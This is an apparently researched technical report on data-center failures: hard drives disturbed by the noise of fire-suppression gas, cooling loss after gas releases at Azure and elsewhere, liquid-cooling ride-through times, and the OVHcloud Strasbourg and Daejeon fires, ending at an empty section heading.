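The engineers placed a loudspeaker one meter from the bare drives. Unlike a gas system, a loudspeaker can repeat the same sound exactly. They played pink noise, a steady hiss with less energy at high frequencies than the sound of escaping gas, first across a broad range of frequencies and then in third-octave bands. The upper edge of each band is about 26% higher in frequency than the lower edge.

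The drives usually lost half their speed when the sound in a single frequency band reached about 120 decibels. For certain drives and frequencies, problems began below 110 decibels. All the drives were sensitive to sound from 500 hertz to more than 8 kilohertz, most critically from 1.6 to 8 kilohertz. Siemens calls the test setup a worst case because a cabinet or computer case would normally stand between the drive and the sound.

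The engineers then measured the same drives during real discharges of nitrogen, argon and gas blends. The noise disturbed the drives, but none lost data or failed permanently.

Fire Buyer describes a discharge with a worse outcome, in which two drives in a storage device failed. All the drives in the device slowed when the gas began to flow, and they slowed most at the start, when the pressure in the cylinders was highest. Most recovered as the flow weakened. When engineers played a recording of a discharge through a powerful audio system, a drive slowed much as it had in the real event. A loudspeaker does not release gas or cool the room, so this is good evidence that noise alone can cause the slowdown. The article does not give the number of drives, the make or the noise level, so the two failures are hard to compare with Siemens' results.

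### The Michigan Tech tests of 14 drives

Dutta (2017), in *Performance of Hard Disk Drives in High Noise Environments*, objects that four drives are too few to represent all drives on the market. Dutta, then a master's student at Michigan Technological University, tested 14 drives with support from Tyco Fire Protection Products, a maker of fire suppression systems. They ranged from a 120-gigabyte laptop drive to 10-terabyte server drives. Two were laptop drives, and the other 12 were larger ones of the kind used in servers, including three filled with helium instead of air.

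Each drive lay on a board in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes, with two loudspeakers half a meter above it. A microphone on the drive's surface measured the sound that actually reached it. A program then went through the following steps:

- It measured the drive's normal speed in the quiet chamber.
- It played noise in one third-octave band at 80 decibels while the drive wrote and read about a gigabyte of data, nine times each, in blocks of varying size.
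- It raised the level by 5 decibels and repeated the measurement.
- When the drive had lost half its normal speed, or the sound had reached 130 decibels, it moved to the next band.

All 14 drives were tested in the bands from 500 hertz to 10 kilohertz. Only a few were tested up to 20 kilohertz, because the loudspeakers began to fail at high volume.

Sensitivity varied widely with the type of drive and the frequency of the sound. Noise as low as 85 decibels affected the laptop drives in some bands between 630 hertz and 2.5 kilohertz. The air-filled server drives were sensitive in the same range, some of them from 90 decibels. The helium drives were less sensitive there and most sensitive between 4 and 10 kilohertz. One helium drive kept more than half its speed at 125 decibels in three bands, but the data also show it at half speed in the band around 20 kilohertz at 80 decibels, the lowest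 level tested.

Dutta concludes that the helium drives lost no performance below 120 decibels in the bands up to 3.15 kilohertz, but the data in the report's appendix show one of them at half speed at 110 decibels in two of those bands. The broader finding that the helium drives did better than the others at lower frequencies still holds. They were also the largest drives in the set, so the test cannot separate the effect of the gas from that of a newer design.

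Two checks make the measurements more credible. Two drives of the same model, tested separately, agreed to within one 5-decibel step, and retested drives gave the same half-speed levels. Bolton and colleagues found the frequency that most disturbed one drive, and it stopped 13 others of the same model. The spread among Dutta's drives therefore comes mostly from differences between models rather than chance, and a sound that stops one drive is likely to stop others of the same model nearby.

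### Why the head leaves the track

Every solid part vibrates most easily at certain frequencies, called resonances, where small repeated pushes build up into a large movement. Bolton and colleagues used a computer model to estimate these movements inside a drive when a single 120-decibel tone hits it from above. In the model, the head moved sideways by up to 9 nanometers and the platter by up to 33. Both figures exceed the limits of 5 and 7.5 nanometers in their example.

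If movement shrinks in proportion to sound pressure, the platter's movement alone would reach the 5-nanometer limit in the model at about 104 decibels, and the head's alone at about 115. Most of Dutta's measured half-speed levels are in that range or a little above it. This gives the model some support, but the agreement is rough because the model covers one tone and one drive design, and a real drive steers its head to cancel part of the error.

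In the model, the head moved vertically by up to 112 nanometers and the platter by up to 156, with a gap of 6 nanometers between them. Bolton and colleagues infer that the head could hit the platter. It would not necessarily do so, because the two may move up and down together and the film of gas pushes the head away from the surface.

Experiments on opened drives support the explanation. Shahrad and colleagues found that sound could stop all four drive models they tested from reading and writing. The drives logged more seek errors (failures to find the right track), and one drive passed a self-test in quiet but failed it while the sound was playing. The researchers then took a drive apart and reported that the harmful frequencies matched the resonances of its platters. Dutta and a fellow student tapped a platter with a miniature hammer and found six strong resonances between about 1 and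 8 kilohertz. The complete drive had slowed in five of the six matching bands, and they could not explain the exception. They also could not measure the arm above about 600 hertz, so its role is less clear.

Sound too high for people to hear can stop a drive in a different way. Bolton and colleagues showed that it can disturb the shock sensor, so the drive parks its head as it would in a fall. Reading and writing then stop at similar sound levels, without slowing gradually first. The researchers confirmed the cause by removing the sensor and repeating the measurement. Discharge noise extends above 20 kilohertz, but nobody has shown that it triggers the sensor in a real data hall.

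### Why drives correct only slower vibrations

Hard drives have had to resist vibration for decades, because dozens of them often share one metal enclosure. *HDD Dynamics Common Language and Tool* (Shumway, Peterson and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of drive makers, server makers and cloud companies, explains why this resistance does not protect them from sound. In the past, most of the disturbance came from neighboring drives and stayed below 2 kilohertz, so manufacturers built controls to correct for it. Sound can shake a drive at frequencies up to 20 kilohertz, which is generally too high for those controls to correct. For the acoustics, the white paper relies on a 2019 paper from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers.

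A drive has less time to correct for vibration at higher frequencies. A vibration at 1 kilohertz reverses direction every half a millisecond, and one at 8 kilohertz every sixteenth of a millisecond. In that time the drive must measure the error, calculate a correction and move the arm. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the head further in the wrong direction.

Sound below 2 kilohertz can also be harmful. In Dutta's tests, laptop drives and air-filled server drives were sensitive to frequencies well below that. A drive's controls can reduce the head's position error, but loud sound at a resonance may still leave the head too far off its track.

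Noise from cooling fans uses up some of a hard drive's tolerance for sound before any gas escapes. As servers have become hotter, their fans have had to spin faster. Shumway and colleagues report that the sound pressure from a fan rises with the fifth power of its speed, while its vibration rises only with the square. Their sample measurements in two server enclosures reached 103 decibels in one band at the drive slot, and most bands between 800 hertz and 6.3 kilohertz were above 90. Many of these readings fell in the zone that one drive manufacturer's guidelines mark as high risk. Siemens says that manufacturers design drives to work in the normal background noise of a data center, up to about 85 decibels. The two accounts are compatible, because a drive directly behind a row of fans is exposed to much louder sound than a person standing in the aisle.

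### Is 110 decibels a safe limit?

The tests give a wider range than the single figure often used to summarize them. According to an article from idw, a German science news service, Siemens' researchers confirmed that sound can damage hard disks from 110 decibels upward.

| Source | Sound level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta, most sensitive laptop drives | From 85 dB in one band | Reduced speed |
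| Siemens, general estimate | Above about 95 dB | Small losses of speed |
| Shumway and colleagues | Generally above 100 dB, broadband | Reduced speed |
| Dutta, average of all 14 drives | 109 to 120 dB, depending on the band | Half speed |
| Siemens, four drives | Usually 120 dB in one band, but below 110 dB for some | Half speed |
| Dutta, one helium drive in three bands | 125 dB | Still above half speed |
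| Siemens, general estimate | Above 140 dB | Possible destruction |

Dutta's half-speed level averages about 114 decibels over the 14 bands from 500 hertz to 10 kilohertz, so 110 decibels is a reasonable and slightly cautious rough figure for a typical drive. It is not a safe limit, because some drives slow down far below it. It is also misleading as a damage threshold, since most of the effects at that level are temporary. The idw article itself notes that the failures operators had seen were usually temporary.

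The most sensitive and most tolerant results differ by 40 decibels, or a factor of 100 in sound pressure, so no single number can represent them all. Buyers also cannot look up a particular drive's sensitivity to noise because, according to Siemens, manufacturers do not include it in their specifications.

The number also means little without the method of measurement. Most of the laboratory thresholds refer to the sound in one third-octave band, but a simple meter in a hall adds up the whole spectrum. Suppose that a discharge reaches the racks at 120 decibels and that its energy is equal in each of the 14 bands that Dutta tested on every drive. The level in each band is then:

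120 − 10 × log₁₀(14) ≈ 108.5 dB

A nozzle that whistles could put almost all of the 120 decibels into one band. Two discharges with the same meter reading can therefore differ by more than 11 decibels at the frequency that affects a drive. Earlier experiments by IBM engineers, which Dutta summarizes, are consistent with this, because broadband noise slowed drives more when tones were added to it. This may be relevant to the whistle in the DigiPlex accident.

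Nozzle makers can report the same noise measurement in very different ways. Siemens shows that a single test of its own quiet nozzle yields either 85.9 or 112.0 decibels. The lower figure is the sound pressure two meters away, in the loudest band up to 5 kilohertz. The higher one is the nozzle's total sound power up to 12.5 kilohertz. The lower figure is well below a 110-decibel limit, but the higher one exceeds it.

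### What the tests say about permanent damage

The laboratory evidence is weakest on hardware loss, which both ING and Nasdaq suffered. Dutta stopped at half speed to spare the drives, having seen early on that performance collapsed beyond that point. The results therefore show how loud a sound must be to halve a drive's speed, but not how much louder it must be to break the drive, or whether drives that slow at lower sound levels also break at lower levels.

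Some of Dutta's drives failed permanently. After repeated runs, the normal speed of several drives changed, in some cases rising by up to 100% just before the drive failed. Dutta calls these observations anecdotal, and the drives were exposed to noise for much longer than they would be in a discharge. One of the faster drives needed about 100 seconds for each measurement even at full speed. If it reached half speed at 110 decibels in every band, a complete run took 98 measurements and nearly three hours. Four runs add up to more than ten hours of noise, whereas inert gas flows for one or two minutes.

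Bolton and colleagues found more direct signs of damage when they checked 15 drives from their experiments. Every drive had bad sectors, which are areas of the platter that the drive has marked as unusable, though nearly all had run for less than 500 hours. By comparison, a Google study they cite found bad sectors in only 9% of consumer drives over eight months. Some of the platters in Bolton's drives had scratches visible to the naked eye.

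One drive had 14,448 bad sectors, more than the other 14 combined, which averaged about 650 each. The drives had heard different sounds for different lengths of time, and there was no matching group kept in quiet for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that a drive may mark a healthy sector as bad after failing to write to it several times. The scratches are stronger evidence of damage, and they suggest that sound can drive the head into the platter. However, the researchers chose sounds that disturb drives, so the result does not show how often a gas discharge would have this effect.

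Siemens' figure of 140 decibels for possible destruction applies to the jet of gas in front of a standard nozzle. One meter from the nozzle in that jet, the noise exceeded the instruments' 150-decibel limit. Drive position may therefore explain the difference between the accidents and the laboratory results. A drive in the path of the gas is exposed to sound levels that no controlled test has used, while one elsewhere in the hall may only slow down, as in Siemens' own discharges.

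### Are newer drives more sensitive?

IBM's engineers suggested narrower tracks as a reason for modern drives' sensitivity. Fire Buyer gives a density of up to 250,000 tracks per inch, or about 100 nanometers between tracks. The tracks in Bolton's example are half as wide, and the permitted error is half as large. If nothing else changed, half the sound pressure, or 6 decibels less, would push the head off the track.

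The measurements do not settle whether denser drives are more sensitive to noise. Shahrad and colleagues found that their denser drives were disturbed over more of the spectrum, but they tested only four models. Dutta's largest drives, by contrast, were among the more tolerant. Siemens first measured noise sensitivity in 2009 and reports that spot checks in 2014 and further tests in 2020 and 2021 confirmed those results, but in the same white paper it also says that sensitivity has changed over the years. Manufacturers have evidently offset at least part of the effect of narrower tracks. Some drives for professional storage now measure vibration and compensate for it, and many give up on a difficult read after a set time so that the array can fetch the data from another drive.

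None of these tests includes a drive made in 2024 or later. Siemens advises operators to ask the manufacturer about the model they intend to use, which is sensible because the published curves are for drives several generations old.

### Finding hostile sound near underwater data centers

Researchers have also studied deliberate sound attacks on drives. A recent University of Florida study looked at underwater data centers, which are sealed pods of servers cooled by the surrounding water. Microsoft and the Chinese company Hailanyun have built them. Sound travels more than four times as fast in water as in air, and it travels farther, so a source outside the pod can affect the drives inside.

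In *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance*, Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2025) also blame the nitrogen that fills the pods, which they describe as denser than air. At equal pressure and temperature, nitrogen is slightly less dense than air and sound travels less than 2% faster in it, so their argument about the water is more convincing.

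The group had already developed a way to detect such sound from inside the pod. Drives constantly measure how far their heads are from the center of the track, and an unusual pattern in these distances is a sign of interference. The sound affects drives closer to the source more, which gives a rough direction but no position. The 2025 work adds two underwater microphones, one fixed to the pod and one on a robot. A computer estimates the source's position and speed from when the sound reaches each microphone and how its pitch shifts as the robot or the source moves, and it updates the estimate as new readings arrive.

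A steady tone makes this hard because every wave looks like the next. Suppose that the wavelength is 1 meter and that the microphones are 10 meters apart. The source can be up to 10 meters closer to one microphone than to the other, in either direction, and a comparison of the two signals cannot distinguish path differences that are a whole meter apart. There are about 20 possible answers:

number of answers ≈ 2 × separation / wavelength

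Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2026) solve the problem in a follow-up paper, *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources*, by sending the robot close to one fixed microphone and then another. When two microphones are less than half a wavelength apart, only one answer is possible. These readings narrow down the source's position, and readings from the more distant microphones then refine it.

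In simulations, the method found the source 91% of the time. In open water, with six fixed microphones on a scale model of a floating data center, the tracking error stayed below 2 meters in nine of ten trials. This is a good result for a prototype, but it depends on the source staying almost still while the robot makes its visits. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that sustained sound can bring down a storage system in about 85 seconds, while automatic recovery may take up to 15 minutes to begin. Monitoring the drives' own position errors needs no robot and could raise the alarm sooner. Neither method keeps the drive heads on their tracks, so the site still needs a response ready when the alarm comes.

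### Why solid-state drives lack this weakness

A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge in memory chips. It has no platter, arm or head that must stay within a few nanometers of a track, so loud sound cannot stop it the way it stops a hard drive. Siemens accepts that solid-state drives can solve the problem, and Abdullah and colleagues describe them as theoretically not susceptible. Both statements are based on the drives' design rather than on noise tests, but the reasoning is strong because every failure traced to a cause in the laboratory involved a moving part or the sensor that protects it.

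Hard drives remain common because they store large amounts of data more cheaply than solid-state drives. According to Abdullah and colleagues, hard drives hold 80–90% of the data in cloud data centers, and solid-state drives hold the 10–20% that needs fast access. A data hall that runs its applications entirely on solid-state drives can therefore still lose archives or backups to noise if they are stored on hard drives in the same room.

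## The gas release that stopped cooling at Microsoft Azure in 2017

A gas discharge can also shut down servers that contain no hard drives, because the alarm that releases the gas often stops the fans that cool the servers. This happened at a Microsoft Azure data center in Ireland on September 29, 2017. Cooling and room temperatures were back to normal within 35 minutes, but some customers had trouble for nearly seven hours.

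### From the release to the outage

Technicians were doing routine maintenance on the fire suppression system when it unexpectedly released inert gas. According to Microsoft's report, quoted by DatacenterDynamics (DCD), the release stopped the air handlers, the large units that cool and circulate the air, "as designed for containment and safety". While staff checked conditions and restarted the air handlers, parts of the affected area became too hot. Some machines detected the heat with their own sensors and shut down or restarted.

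Others did not shut down in a controlled way, and engineers needed more time to repair them. Microsoft said the disruption lasted 6 hours and 48 minutes, from 13:27 to 20:15 UTC. It affected virtual machines, backup and 11 other services, with problems ranging from slow responses to complete unavailability (Sverdlik, 2017, *Microsoft Says Azure Outage Caused by Accidental Fire-Suppression Gas Release*). Microsoft said that customers who ran duplicate virtual machines on separate groups of hardware would not have been affected. Duplicates cost more, so some customers do without them.

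Reports differ on what triggered the release. GeekWire wrote that maintenance workers accidentally released the gas, while Darrow (2017), in *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft’s Azure Cloud*, blamed an errant fire alarm. Microsoft's wording does not favor either account, and the company said it would analyze the maintenance to find out why the gas escaped.

### Why the fans stop

Fans that bring in outside air can dilute the gas within minutes. Suppose that the gas has lowered the oxygen level to 12.5%, and that the fans then bring in six room volumes of air an hour, which mixes evenly. After t hours the oxygen level is:

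O₂ = 20.9% − 8.4% × e^(−6t)

It passes 15% after about three and a half minutes and reaches 17.8% after ten minutes, the usual minimum time for holding the gas. A smoldering component could flare up again well before firefighters arrive. The case for stopping the fans is weaker where they only recirculate the room's air, as in the FSSA and FIA tests.

Gas can also prolong a cooling failure it did not cause, by keeping engineers out of the hall. DCD's *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff block access* describes a 2021 outage at an Amazon data center. The air handlers failed first and the temperature rose. A suppression system that should have responded only to smoke then released its gas. Amazon said its operators would normally have restored cooling before customers noticed. Instead they waited about an hour while the fire department inspected the building and the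 oxygen level recovered, and the outage lasted three hours.

### How fast a hall heats up

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Suppose that a hall has 1 megawatt of servers and 5,000 cubic meters of air, and that the air absorbs all the heat. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and each kilogram takes about 1,005 joules to warm by 1°C. The air then warms at:

1,000,000 W / (5,000 m³ × 1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·°C) ≈ 0.17°C per second, or 10°C per minute

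At that rate a hall that starts at 24°C reaches 44°C in two minutes.

Real halls warm more slowly because the air is a small part of what has to heat up. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, explain that servers, walls and floors absorb heat too. Even a hot server absorbs some, because as the air entering it gets warmer, less heat passes from its components to the air, and the rest warms the circuit boards and the metal case.

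In one of their examples, a room of 30 by 24 by 4 meters holds 400 kilowatts of equipment in 100 racks, each weighing 545 kilograms. If the equipment heated only the air, the air would warm by about 7°C a minute. If the racks store heat about as well as steel, at roughly 500 joules per kilogram per degree, they can absorb nearly eight times as much heat as the air for the same rise in temperature. Racks and air together would then warm by only about 0.8°C a minute. But heat takes time to spread into the metal, so the air warms faster at first. Lin and colleagues put the initial rise at 5°C a minute or more in some rooms.

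On Friday, August 17, 2018, a thunderstorm stopped the pumps of the building's cooling circuit at UPPMAX, the computing center of Uppsala University in Sweden. The room lost cooling at 15:08 and warmed by about 1°C a minute (UPPMAX, 2018). At that rate, it had warmed by about 18°C when staff began an emergency shutdown of all systems at 15:26. The pumps were running again by 15:55, but the last systems did not return until Monday.

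The room at Uppsala warmed at a tenth of the rate in the air-only example. A 1-megawatt hall would warm that slowly if the air and everything else in it together absorbed ten times as much heat as the air alone, which is close to the ratio in the rack calculation. The log doesn't include the electrical load or the size of the room, so the match may be partly coincidence.

Denser rooms overheat much sooner after the cooling stops. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* (2014) summarizes a study by Kishor Khankari of how long this takes. The table's results for the three lower densities are for rooms supplied with air at 18°C. Upsite does not give the supply temperature for the densest rooms.

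| Heat per cabinet | Time to reach 35°C | Time to reach 46°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | More than 5 minutes | More than 5 minutes |
| 2.5 kW | 3 minutes 15 seconds | More than 5 minutes |
| 5 kW | 45 seconds | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 10–20 kW | 35–45 seconds | 65–80 seconds, but over 3 minutes with 100 cabinets |

At high density, cooling the room more in advance helps little, but keeping the fans running helps much more. Upsite cites a paper from the computer maker Dell in which backup power for the fans extended the available time from ten seconds to five minutes, in a room with 350 watts of equipment per square foot. Moving air carries heat to cooler surfaces and, where the pumps still run, to the cold water in the pipes.

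A gas release removes that advantage because the interlock stops the fans even when they have power, so the cold water in the air handlers can do little to cool the servers. An operator who has tested the hall only against power cuts may therefore overestimate how long the servers can keep running after a discharge.

A room also heats unevenly when its air handlers stop, which may be why Microsoft found high temperatures only in isolated areas. The servers' fans keep running and pull the servers' hot exhaust back in. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, the aisles that normally supply cold air soon became hotter than the aisles that collect the exhaust.

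### Why recovery took longer than the loss of cooling

The last Azure services recovered more than six hours after the temperature returned to normal. Sverdlik reports that they could not recover until one storage scale unit did. A storage scale unit is a large group of storage machines that Azure manages together. Virtual machines keep their data on these units and cannot resume work without them. Engineers also have to check the data on machines that stopped abruptly, much as ING and Nasdaq checked their backup systems.

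A later failure that did not involve heat shows these delays in more detail. In February 2026 an electrical fault cut power to a data center in Azure's West US region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the site had full power again at 11:29 UTC, but storage recovered only at 19:05 and the last servers at 23:30. Two of the six storage scale units were slow to return because many of their machines could not fetch the files they needed to start, and engineers had to recover them by hand. So many servers also needed repair at once that the automatic recovery system fell behind.

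An orderly shutdown should avoid some of this work. In June 2018, high temperature in a data center in North Europe, the region affected in 2017, led to what Azure called a structured shutdown of some storage and network devices to protect hardware and data. In a notice reposted by the software company Optimizely, Azure warned that some customers might have trouble for a sustained period even after engineers had fixed the temperature, so an orderly shutdown at best shortens the recovery.

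### Protecting hardware at the price of service

Machines shut themselves down when they overheat to avoid burning out. A stopped service can return within hours, but replacing a burned-out server can take longer, as Nasdaq found after the discharge at Väsby.

Azure's West Europe region had what Microsoft (2025) calls a thermal event on November 5, 2025. w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* (2025) quotes a Microsoft statement that a power sag, or brief drop in voltage, took all the cooling units offline. The heat then triggered the safety mechanisms built into the server clusters. Microsoft also attributes the power sag to the thermal event in the statement, but it is more likely that the sag caused the thermal event.

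At about 17:00 UTC, storage units went offline in a single availability zone, one of the separate groups of data centers that make up a region. Services in other zones could also fail if they depended on those units, according to IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025). The Dutch national rail operator reported delays. Metallic's *Platform Degradition* (2025) reports that one storage unit was working again by 02:03 the next morning and all of them by 06:58, almost 14 hours after the outage began. Their return within a day suggests that the shutdown protected most of the hardware.

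Automatic shutdown does not always work so well. In 2023 a power sag took chillers offline at an Azure site in Australia. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that some storage machines shut down gracefully while others had "components fried". So many were offline that some customers could not reach any copy of their data. A lower temperature limit might have saved more components, but it would also shut machines down in milder incidents that would not have damaged them.

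### Liquid-cooled AI racks

Many AI servers produce too much heat for air to remove efficiently, so their hottest chips sit under cold plates, which are metal plates with liquid flowing through them. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, define ride-through time as the worst-case time between a loss of cooling and an interruption to computing. This time is usually much shorter with liquid cooling than with air. Systems that submerge whole servers in tanks are a partial exception, because the tanks hold more liquid to absorb the heat.

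The heat balance of a rack explains the difference. In simplified notation, *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) writes it as:

C × dT/dt = Q − (T − T_room)/R − k × flow × (T − T_in)

C is the heat needed to warm the rack by one degree, T is its temperature and Q is the heat its chips produce. The second term on the right is the heat that leaks into the room, with R as the resistance to that leak. The third is the heat the coolant removes, which depends on the flow and on the coolant's arrival temperature, T_in. If the flow stops, the third term falls to zero. Little heat leaks into the room, so the temperature rises at a rate close to Q/C. That rate is high because Q is very large and C includes only the chips, the cold plates, the pipes and the water standing in them.

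The most useful measurement comes from a call for research proposals, ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, with a deadline in December 2025. It cites tests in which liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle, or slow themselves down to limit heat, about 30 seconds after the flow stopped. Those servers were rated at no more than 160 watts. By comparison, *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives 1,200 watts for a single graphics processor in Nvidia's GB200. If the heat capacity and the temperature margin stayed the same, the time would shrink in proportion to the power:

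30 s × 160 / 1,200 = 4 s

This estimate is rough because a bigger chip usually has a bigger cold plate. It fits Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), which says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives less than a second for a high-power chip.

| Equipment | Time after cooling stops | Source |
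|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled servers | At least 1 minute, often several, before they slow down | ASHRAE |
| Liquid-cooled servers up to 160 W | About 30 seconds before they slow down | ASHRAE |
| Dense AI systems | Seconds to critical temperature | Schneider Electric |
| A high-power chip | Under 1 second to its thermal limit | Vertiv |

The two shortest figures come from companies that sell cooling and backup power equipment, and neither comes with a published test. They also measure different things, since a chip that reaches its limit may slow down or switch off long before it is damaged. ASHRAE found no published data on how fast coolant may safely warm after a failure, so designers have little to check the vendors' figures against. No one disputes that liquid cooling leaves less time to respond. An executive at the data center company NTT, which has more than 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled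 capacity, said in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that there is "a lot less time" to deal with a stoppage, though NTT had not had a major failure.

Spare pumps normally take over when a pump fails, according to Schneider Electric, and some sites add a small tank or extra pipe volume to slow the warming. A person can't diagnose a fault in four seconds, so these protections have to act automatically.

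If a gas release stopped the fans in such a hall, the coolant pumps might keep running, so the main processors could stay cool, but the rest of the equipment would heat up. Davis and Bizo estimate that the parts under cold plates produce 70–80% of a server's heat, which leaves 20–30% for the air to remove. In a 100-kilowatt rack, that is 20–30 kilowatts, more than an entire cabinet produced in Khankari's densest rooms. This heat comes from parts such as memory, power regulators and storage, which Vertiv warns may have weaker protection against overheating than the processors.

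Some liquid-cooled halls depend on the fans even more, because their cooling units pass heat from the liquid into the room's air instead of into a separate water circuit. In such a hall, stopping the air handlers would eventually overheat the main processors too, even with every pump running.

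## Data center fires that protection did not stop: Strasbourg 2021 and Daejeon 2025

Whether needless gas releases are an acceptable risk depends partly on how much damage a fire does when nothing puts it out. In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one data center of the French company OVHcloud (OVH) and part of another. None of the buildings on the site had automatic extinguishing. In September 2025 a lithium-ion battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 96 systems, including one that held officials' files that had no backup.

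### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

The Strasbourg fire began on the ground floor of the SBG2 building. According to BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French investigation, cameras recorded flames in two rooms at almost the same moment. One room held lead batteries, and the other held the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that draws on them to keep servers running until generators start.

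The investigators could not establish the cause. Technicians had worked on the UPS in the days before the fire because it kept switching modes for no known reason. A sensor behind it recorded unusual humidity about 80 minutes before the first alarm. Moisture can cause a short circuit, but the reading may have been an error. OVH had no record of the unit's voltage and current that night.

| Time on March 10 | Event |
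|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | The fire alarm sounds |
| 12:37 a.m. | A guard finds thick black smoke on the ground floor |
| 12:59 a.m. | Firefighters arrive, see electric arcs and ask for a power cut |
| 1:13 a.m. | OVH shuts off backup power to SBG2 |
| 1:42 a.m. | The fire covers the whole floor above |
| 1:50 a.m. | The grid company cuts the site's supply |
| 2:14 a.m. | The whole building is burning, and some of its circuits are still live |
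| 2:57 a.m. | A fireboat arrives |
| 10:02 a.m. | The fire is out |

The smoke detectors worked and nobody was hurt. But the detectors could only raise the alarm, and the people on duty had only hand-held extinguishers.

### Why the fire spread

SBG2 cooled its servers with outside air, so its designers had made it easy for air to move through the building. This also let smoke spread, and within 15 minutes it had set off detectors on every floor. The floors were wood with a coating meant to resist fire for one hour. Next door, SBG3 was protected by two-hour fire walls and was damaged much less than SBG1, a stack of container modules that lost four of its 12 rooms.

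Firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water while the building was live, and the backup power equipment made the power hard to shut off. The site had no main switch that was easy to reach in a fire. Its generators would have started automatically when the grid supply stopped, so staff had to disable them first. The batteries then kept supplying current for about 20 minutes. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe at about 2:30 a.m., nearly two hours after the alarm, although its account of the firefighters' work gives 3:28 a.m. as the time the last current stopped.

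Water was also in short supply. The investigators found a single hydrant, which supplied less than 1,000 liters a minute (60 cubic meters an hour). Each of the fireboat's two water cannons could deliver 4,500 liters a minute. OVH (2022) replied that there was a second hydrant about 150 meters from the first, but did not know whether the firefighters had used it.

An automatic water system could have started before anyone cut the power and without putting a firefighter near live equipment. BEA-RI lists the lack of one among the factors that helped the fire spread. It is less certain that gas would have saved SBG2, because it would probably have escaped from a building designed to let outside air through. Even a well-sealed battery room would have contained only one of the two fires, so a gas system would also have needed closed rooms around the UPS, with dampers to shut off the airflow.

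OVH pointed out that no rule had required automatic extinguishing, and that the French industry's guide to data center fire safety appeared ten years after the company designed SBG2. It nevertheless decided to install automatic extinguishing at every site that lacked it. It also planned two-hour fire walls, separate battery rooms and fire dampers linked to the detectors.

### Backups in the same building

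At the peak of the outage, about 3.6 million websites were offline. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* reports that about 65,000 customers were affected and that most services returned within three to four weeks. Smoke in a disconnected battery room on March 19 delayed restoration by several days.

Many of the customers who permanently lost data had not bought OVH's optional backup, but at least one had. France Bati Courtage, which runs websites for a network of building brokers, paid for daily backups under a contract that required storage "physically isolated" from its server. More than three weeks after the fire, OVH told the company that the copies had been in the same building and had burned too.

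The company sued for about €6.5 million. Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole's *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023) called the lack of automatic extinguishing surprising and unusual, but found that it broke no law and that nobody had shown it contributed to the destruction. This conflicts less with BEA-RI's findings than it seems to, because the judges were deciding whether OVH was at fault, whereas BEA-RI was looking for ways to prevent the next fire. According to BTW Media, an appeal court in 2025 upheld the finding that OVH had breached the contract, because it could not return the backup. But the court did not fault OVH for keeping the backup nearby, and it cut the award to €1,800.48.

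"Physically isolated" can mean a different machine, a different room or a different city. A copy on another machine in the same building protects against a broken drive but not against a fire.

### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service runs data centers for the South Korean government. On September 26, 2025, a fire began at its Daejeon site, which housed 647 systems, about 40% of the total. Vice Interior Minister Kim Minjae said workers were moving UPS batteries to the basement when one caught fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment*. That battery's power was already off. Disconnecting a charged battery leaves energy stored in its cells, so the precaution made the work safer for the electricians but did not rule out a fire.

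The Daejeon fire burned 384 battery packs and most of one floor, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. It directly damaged 96 systems, and the other 551 went down without burning. Kim explained in Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems* that the fire had disrupted the air conditioning and that staff shut systems down before the servers could overheat. About 85% of the stopped systems therefore went offline because the hall lost cooling, as in the 2017 Azure outage, and the shutdown probably saved much of their hardware.

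It is unclear whether the gas in Daejeon reached the fire in time and failed to stop it, came too late, or never reached it. The fire is therefore good evidence of what burning batteries can do to a compute hall, but weak evidence of how well gas works against them.

The worst data loss was in G-Drive, an online storage system for officials' work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, so the government judged it hard to recover. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* cites an interior ministry source who blames the lack of a backup on G-Drive's size. That is a weak excuse, since 86 drives of 10 terabytes, a size on sale by 2017, could have held one copy.

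The same source said the other 95 destroyed systems had backup data. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, using figures from the office of lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung, reports that none of the 96 had disaster recovery. These claims can both be true because a backup is a copy of the data, while disaster recovery also needs machines elsewhere that can run the service. A ministry with only a backup has to find and set up new servers before it can restore the service.

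Two days after the fire began, the ministry expected to restore the 96 systems in about two weeks but said the exact time was still unclear, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. On October 2, the government was still adding staff to speed up the recovery, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*.

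### Why gas does not stop a battery fire

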